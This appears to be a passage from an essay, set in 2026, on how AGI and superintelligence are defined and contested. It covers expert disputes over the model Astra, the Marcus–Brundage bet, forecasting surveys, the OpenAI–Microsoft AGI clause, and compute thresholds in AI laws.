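In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicts that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Researchers could check this, and he may well be right. But he was doubting that Astra matched *all* human mental abilities. The definition in OpenAI's charter only requires AI to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, so an AI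 could fail at some things a child can do and still meet it.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects mainly to how models learn. According to Musser, Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether language models are AGI, because Bach requires efficiency while Agüera y Arcas requires breadth.

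Goertzel's reply is harder to classify. He had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is a weak objection, since an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do would qualify under many definitions. The second might be a factual claim, but he would need to say what would count as evidence of a spark. He also has a stake in the answer because his organisation, SingularityNET, develops its own AI.

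Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks nobody can judge the claim yet because the definitions are too unstable. In response to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", she asks smarter than which humans, at what, and with which tools. She also asks why economic value should determine what counts as general intelligence, when that value depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward.

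The disagreement is also partly about who gets to see the evidence. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access to Astra. Huxiu notes that almost all the favourable examples came from early testers or OpenAI's partners, and that one OpenAI demonstration video compressed 2 minutes 54 seconds of work into 15 seconds. These are good reasons to wait for independent tests, though ARC Prize had already run one. Astra did extremely well in it at unfamiliar games.

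A week after the launch, AGI Society, a research association, compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that no such test is generally accepted.

The proposals AGI Society lists test very different abilities. Turing's imitation game requires human-like conversation. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. For both of these tests, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the "coffee test", a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home, which a model without a body cannot attempt. The employment test, proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.

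OpenAI's own results give mixed evidence on the employment test. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These benchmarks contain deliberately difficult tasks, so the scores don't mean that Astra fails at half of ordinary office work, but they also don't show that it outperforms people at most of it.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other models did. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof. OpenAI used Astra to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra alone, whereas the proof shows what OpenAI's systems can do together.

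### The ten-task bet

Marcus had a more specific standard. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| | Task | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|
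| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adults |
| 2 | Do much the same for new novels | Ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adults |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adults |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
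| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Experts |
| 7 | Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, almost without human help | The most proficient people |
| 8 | Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, almost without human help | The most proficient people |
| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, almost without human help | The most proficient people |
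| 10 | Translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people |

An AI that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the last four. If one of those was translating proofs, it would also have to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a major discovery. That is a much higher standard than matching a typical adult. The ordinary tasks are demanding too, since the biographies have to match the obituaries in The New York Times.

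The terms are lenient in other ways. Different systems may do different tasks, as long as the tasks do not require ten completely separate systems. Developers may adapt a system to a task within reasonable limits, which Marcus and Brundage suggest could be about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task that nobody has tried also counts as a success if the judges decide that an AI could have done it.

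According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. That is not fully decisive, because the judges will also consider what is feasible.

The fourth task looks closest to being met. Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with OpenAI's harness, and Tom's Hardware says it can finish the puzzle game Portal in a few hours. But the task requires learning almost any new game, and Astra's training data may well include guides to Portal, which came out in 2007.

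AI has also made progress on the tenth task, which Marcus and Brundage made easier after a mathematician raised concerns about it. An AI now has to translate 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs may build only on results that are already in computer-checkable libraries or close to them. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is one impressive example of this kind of translation, but the bet requires all 20 translations to be correct.

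The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, after Marcus's comment, might count towards the ninth task. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics qualifies as science and how much of the work was Claude's rather than Levent Alpöge's.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Results in 2026 have since improved Brundage's chances. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does.

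### Who has moved the bar?

Sceptics and companies accuse each other of changing what AGI means. Forrester says the biggest mistake independent critics make is to keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Fortune reported in March that some computer scientists think companies like the term because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim great progress towards it. Musser sees some truth in both complaints. Researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, and now AI companies are trying to erase it.

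Changing a criterion can be reasonable. The psychologist Anna Ivanova points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, but people now value reasoning about new problems more. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence, so people who had used chess as a criterion had reason to drop it. It is more suspicious when someone replaces their own criterion without explanation after a system meets it.

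Forrester accuses Marcus of something like this. Marcus helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, then responded to Huang by citing the ten tasks in the bet. But the bet dates from December 2024, ten months before that definition and almost two years before Astra, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. Nobody has shown that Astra meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either.

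Forrester has a stronger case about how hard the tasks are. Marcus and Brundage say they combined criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. Marcus's earlier list of five tasks had no prizewinning books or discoveries, though it included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the bet leaves out. He therefore made the test harder in some respects, but he did so before any AI had passed the earlier one. A fairer test of his consistency will come if the judges rule that AI has done eight of the ten tasks.

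The Turing test better supports the accusation that sceptics keep changing their standards. Many people once treated it as the standard for machine intelligence, and few gave up their doubts when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it. However, critics such as Searle were consistent, because they had rejected the test decades before any machine came close to passing it. ARC Prize was also consistent in not calling Astra AGI, since it had already warned against treating high scores as proof.

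Among company leaders, Huang is the clearest case of changing the standard for AGI. In one conversation, he replaced Fridman's successful company with a short-lived app. Brockman's case is less clear. In spring 2026, R&D World quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected AGI to remain uneven but to be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By September, he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Astra scored 72.6% on one computer-use benchmark, up from its predecessor's 65.7%, but Brockman did not explain how it met the standard he had described in the spring. He may have lowered that standard or simply been impressed by Astra.

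Some who say that AGI has arrived have kept to criteria they set earlier. Agüera y Arcas uses the same criterion as he did in 2023. Forrester applied three criteria it had published 13 months before Astra, though it said the model only just passed two of them and called the third, collaboration, "the thin leg".

Neither accusation has much support in what these people said before and after a system met a criterion. A more common problem is that they never stated a criterion, which makes it hard to refute their claims or hold them to what they said. Huang's September post, for example, gave no definition, and Goertzel did not say what would show a creative spark.

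Financial interests are a reason to ask for a definition and evidence, though they do not show who is right. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, including $89 billion from its data-centre business, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian-language article *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. OpenAI sells Astra, and Forrester sells advice to companies deciding what to do about AGI. Marcus sells books and has a public reputation as a sceptic, although he founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. Neither he nor Brundage can profit from their bet, because the money goes to charity.

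### From AGI to superintelligence

By November 2026, some executives had moved on to claiming superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis marked its arrival, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argued that AI had now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and that in other fields it still lacked knowledge specific to them, context and practical know-how, not raw intelligence.

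The proof is an extraordinary achievement, but Wang's conclusion does not follow from it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers nearly all fields, and the proof is evidence about only one. Other work may be difficult mostly because it requires the context and know-how that Wang mentions.

A person may also have proved the hypothesis without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they were still checking it in November. If the proof is correct, the problem was extremely hard but not beyond human ability.

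Understanding AI considers two readings of the result. AI may be close to the kind of superintelligence Bostrom warned about, or the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. This is a factual disagreement, which researchers can investigate by testing whether models that improve at mathematics also improve at work where no computer can check the answer. METR's finding that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement supports the second reading for now.

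## Do the labels change forecasts, public opinion and policy?

Wang's claim about superintelligence could matter even if it is wrong, because investors, voters and officials may act on it. Researchers have measured only a few such effects of labels like "AGI", although many people assume the effects are large. The best evidence is about forecasts.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked in two different ways when machines would outperform people at everything.

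| Name | Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2037 | 2116 |

Both questions were explicitly about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist largely of tasks. If a machine could do every task better than a person, it could presumably do a surgeon's whole job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke.

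Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. Some researchers may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The questions also came with different introductions. Only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, people estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. (The most popular category for the last jobs was computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast.)

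Even the format of a question affects forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a given chance of being reached, such as 50%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a given time, such as 20 years. Under the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

The term "high-level machine intelligence" has changed meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, introduced it because "human-level intelligence" was vague and put some people off. They meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Grace and colleagues kept the term but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

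In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mistakenly attach the older definition to the newer results. This mistake makes the 69-year gap look natural, since machines would probably match typical workers in most professions long before they beat everyone in all of them.

### What remains when the definition is fixed

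The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, it asked them about a much more specific kind of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks.

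In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. If one person held all the median expert's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be

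0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The experts also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. A forecasting site needs criteria that somebody can check, which usually narrows the definition of AGI and probably makes the forecast dates earlier. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* describes its definition as setting an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question on the site. But Metaculus users differ from the institute's experts in other ways, so the definition may not explain the whole 17-year difference.

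Some public disputes become much smaller when both sides say what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first appears, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because economic effects can lag decades behind a technology, as they did with electricity.

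The "AI 2027" team and Kapoor and Narayanan, who view AI as normal technology, have a similar dispute about how radically AI will change the world. Yet in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Arguing that today's AI is spreading like earlier technologies therefore contradicts neither side.

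Other disagreements remain even when the question is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters.

Sarma and colleagues report on another survey, from 2025, in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, the next year. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey knew what they were predicting, yet they expected AI to need 27 years for problems of this kind, and it took three.

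Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement about AGI comes from definitions. To find out, researchers could ask the same people to forecast when AI will meet each of several definitions, presented in random order with the same introduction and format. They could then compare how much the dates varied between definitions with how much they varied between people.

### What a name does to people's judgement

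What a system is called can change what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two experiments on software that makes or supports decisions (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021). In one, 397 people read about a system under one of ten names, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated properties such as how complex, controllable and humanlike it seemed, and judged whether such systems or people would be better at tasks such as medical diagnosis.

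The other experiment, with 622 people, used short descriptions of decisions at work, such as hiring staff or scheduling shifts. Langer and colleagues took the descriptions from an earlier study and changed only the name of the system. Across the two experiments, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

This is good evidence that names matter when people know little else. Participants in the first experiment had only the name to judge by, with no information about how the system worked or what it was for. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year might not care much whether its maker calls it AGI. The experiments did not test the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "PhD-level", so they cannot show how strongly people react to those.

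Polls about advanced AI are also hard to interpret because respondents may understand the terms differently. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while the Pew Research Center found that far more of them were concerned about AI than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes how researchers tried to explain the difference by repeating one of the polls with 500 American adults and using AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had in mind. Respondents were thinking of different things when they answered questions about "AI". People probably differ even more about what "AGI" means, since the term is less familiar.

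Depending on the question, the public can seem more or less impressed by AI than experts are. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In it, 49% of American adults expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. That sounds much bolder than the forecast of 2050 from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

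But that panel also forecast when AI would reach a precise milestone on METR's scale, completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The experts expected this by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the members of the public not until 2037. The two surveys questioned different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, many people may take "expert-level" to mean something that already partly exists, such as a chatbot that passes medical exams.

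### What driving levels did for drivers

Morris and colleagues think the levels of driving automation made it possible to discuss policy and progress clearly, and that levels of AGI could do the same. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the driving levels in its J3016 standard.

| Level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
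| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it has a problem | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation have been useful to officials, who can tell from a car's level whether a person is supposed to be watching the road. The American road-safety regulator adopted the levels in 2016, and California uses them in its rules for self-driving cars.

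Drivers mostly see product names instead of levels, and the names can mislead them. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the product names but not the makers. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 6% thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, twice the share for the other systems. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name was misleading.

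A better name would not solve the whole problem. In 2022, the institute reported on a survey of about 600 regular users of such systems. In it, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The name "Super Cruise" hardly suggests that the car can drive itself, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may shape owners' views of the car more than its name does.

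The precedent also fits levels of AGI less well than it first appears to. A driving level specifies how the car and driver share the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car could drive more smoothly than a Level 3 car and still require the driver's constant attention. Morris and colleagues' performance levels compare an AI with people and do not specify when a user should check its work. Their separate scale of autonomy is much closer to the driving levels. In company announcements, "AGI" is more like "Autopilot" than "Level 2", because it suggests an ability without specifying what people still have to do.

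### The AGI clause

For several years, commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later committed much more, in return for exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's models. But Huxiu recounts that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's private property.

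According to Huxiu, the original contract between OpenAI and Microsoft did not define AGI. This was a serious weakness, because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by disputing it. The companies changed the arrangement three times.

| Date | What would trigger a change in Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| Original terms | OpenAI's board declares AGI |
| 2023 | Also, reportedly, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
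| October 2025 | A declaration of AGI that an independent panel of experts has verified |
| April 2026 | No AGI trigger; fixed dates instead |

A profit test is easier to check than a test of intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertising might earn $100 billion, while an AGI might earn little if several companies had one and competition drove down the price. The expert panel prevented OpenAI from being the only judge of its own work, but it would still have needed to decide what AGI meant.

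In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they removed the AGI clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. Under the terms OpenAI announced in April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and these payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

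OpenAI says the new agreement gives both companies more predictability, which is a plausible reason to prefer a date to a disputed concept. Brockman welcomed reporters to the age of AGI just over four months later but, as Huxiu notes, this sequence does not prove a motive.

### Why safety rules use other thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly avoid general levels of intelligence too. Sarma and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three call for stronger precautions when a model gains particular dangerous capabilities, because a system could be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity or biology well before it counted as AGI under any definition. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that can do AI research by itself.

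Thresholds of this kind also help a company choose the right precautions. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can block certain requests and screen users. If the model could do AI research by itself, preventing its theft and monitoring what it does inside the company might matter more. The safety team could not work out which precautions to take from a report that the model had reached "Competent AGI".

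Laws also have to specify, before any test results exist, which developers must test their models. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, both use the amount of computation that goes into training to identify these developers.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce its risks |
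| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents |
| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |

Developers can estimate the computation in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

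Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds crude, though attractive because officials can observe and administer them fairly easily. The same amount of computation can produce models of quite different ability, companies may design a model to stay just below the threshold, and the information is often secret. Better training methods also let a developer get the same ability from less computation each year, so a fixed threshold can miss a capable new model while covering an older, weaker one.

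Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger. It identifies companies that can afford the extra work, so a small company with a dangerous model would avoid the heaviest duties in SB 53.

A general intelligence level would measure ability more directly, but a company could delay regulation for years by arguing in court about what share of tasks counts as "most" or which people to compare its model with.

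The laws still describe abilities in words. The EU Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, which are close to Morris and colleagues' two dimensions. The European Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not a systemic risk. SB 53 names the harms it is meant to prevent, including expert-level help with making biological weapons and AI that escapes its developer's control. Both laws use computation mainly to select models for a closer look.

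Definitions can influence policy before there is any law. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. First they learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked the government for support, saying it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI.

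The participants' advice depended partly on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures.

Sarma and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they say that these exercises directly demonstrated the importance of definitions. Predd and colleagues did not assign definitions at random, so someone who already favoured a tough policy towards China might have preferred a definition of AGI that justified one. A stronger test would give half the groups one written definition and half another, and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged.

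### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

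The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This narrow definition excludes AlphaFold, AI that merely matches people, and AI that is far better than anyone at mathematics but poor at several other things. People who want AI to cure diseases or prove theorems can therefore support the ban without giving up most of what they hope for.

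A ban on superintelligence would allow much more powerful systems if it used the definition from Genewein and colleagues, who call an AI superintelligent only when it outperforms large groups of experts. If Wang is right that superintelligence arrived with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a ban on developing it would already be too late.

The harder problem is that the definition describes a finished system, whereas the statement would ban its development. A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will outperform everyone at nearly everything, and by the time tests showed this, the ban would have failed. A law would therefore need a limit that applied earlier, such as one on computation or on how much AI research machines may do by themselves. Any such limit would also stop some projects that would never have produced superintelligence, and supporters of the statement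 might disagree about how many of those to give up.

The condition about public support would need a definition too. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, two-thirds of adults thought that advanced AI was likely (a chance of at least 61%) to do significant harm to humanity if built without proper safeguards. Because the question specified that safeguards were missing, the result does not show how many people expect harm from AI as companies develop it. The institute campaigns on the issue, so more surveys by independent researchers, which it encourages, would be especially useful.

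### Do levels prepare people or feed hype?

Supporters of levels expect them to give people time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans. They suggest two triggers: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. At a meeting in Washington attended by two members of Congress, participants discussed which warning signs would show a shift towards more general and autonomous AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). These are sensible ways to use a scale, although Sarma and colleagues' triggers are specific capabilities, not general levels.

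Critics worry that the same vocabulary spreads hype or alarm. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* claims that the language and timelines of AI policy come from about 50 people in a small Californian subculture. It doesn't measure that influence, and the number is presumably not literal.

There is better evidence that a label can distort news reports. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that implied its forecasters were confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. The forecasters say they were never confident of this. Putting the year in the scenario's title probably made this mistake more likely, even though they had stated their uncertainty.

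A distorted report does not necessarily change what readers believe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
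| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Several prominent people said during those months that AGI had arrived, but the public's expectations hardly changed. Superforecasters, who follow the evidence closely, changed their minds the most. The small change among the public counts somewhat against the idea that talk of AGI easily sways people, and equally against the hope that it would prepare them. The evidence is weak, because many in the public group may not have heard the claims, and the survey ended before GPT-6 Astra launched.

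An experiment could separate the effect of the label from that of the news. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a suitable design. People answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles that describes AI systems in either human-like or plain terms, and then answer again. Researchers could use the same method to show three groups the same test results, under the heading "AGI" for one group, as a level on a scale for another, and as a list of what the system can and cannot do for the third. They could then ask people what they expect the system to get wrong, whether they would let it act without supervision, and how soon they think it will affect their own work.
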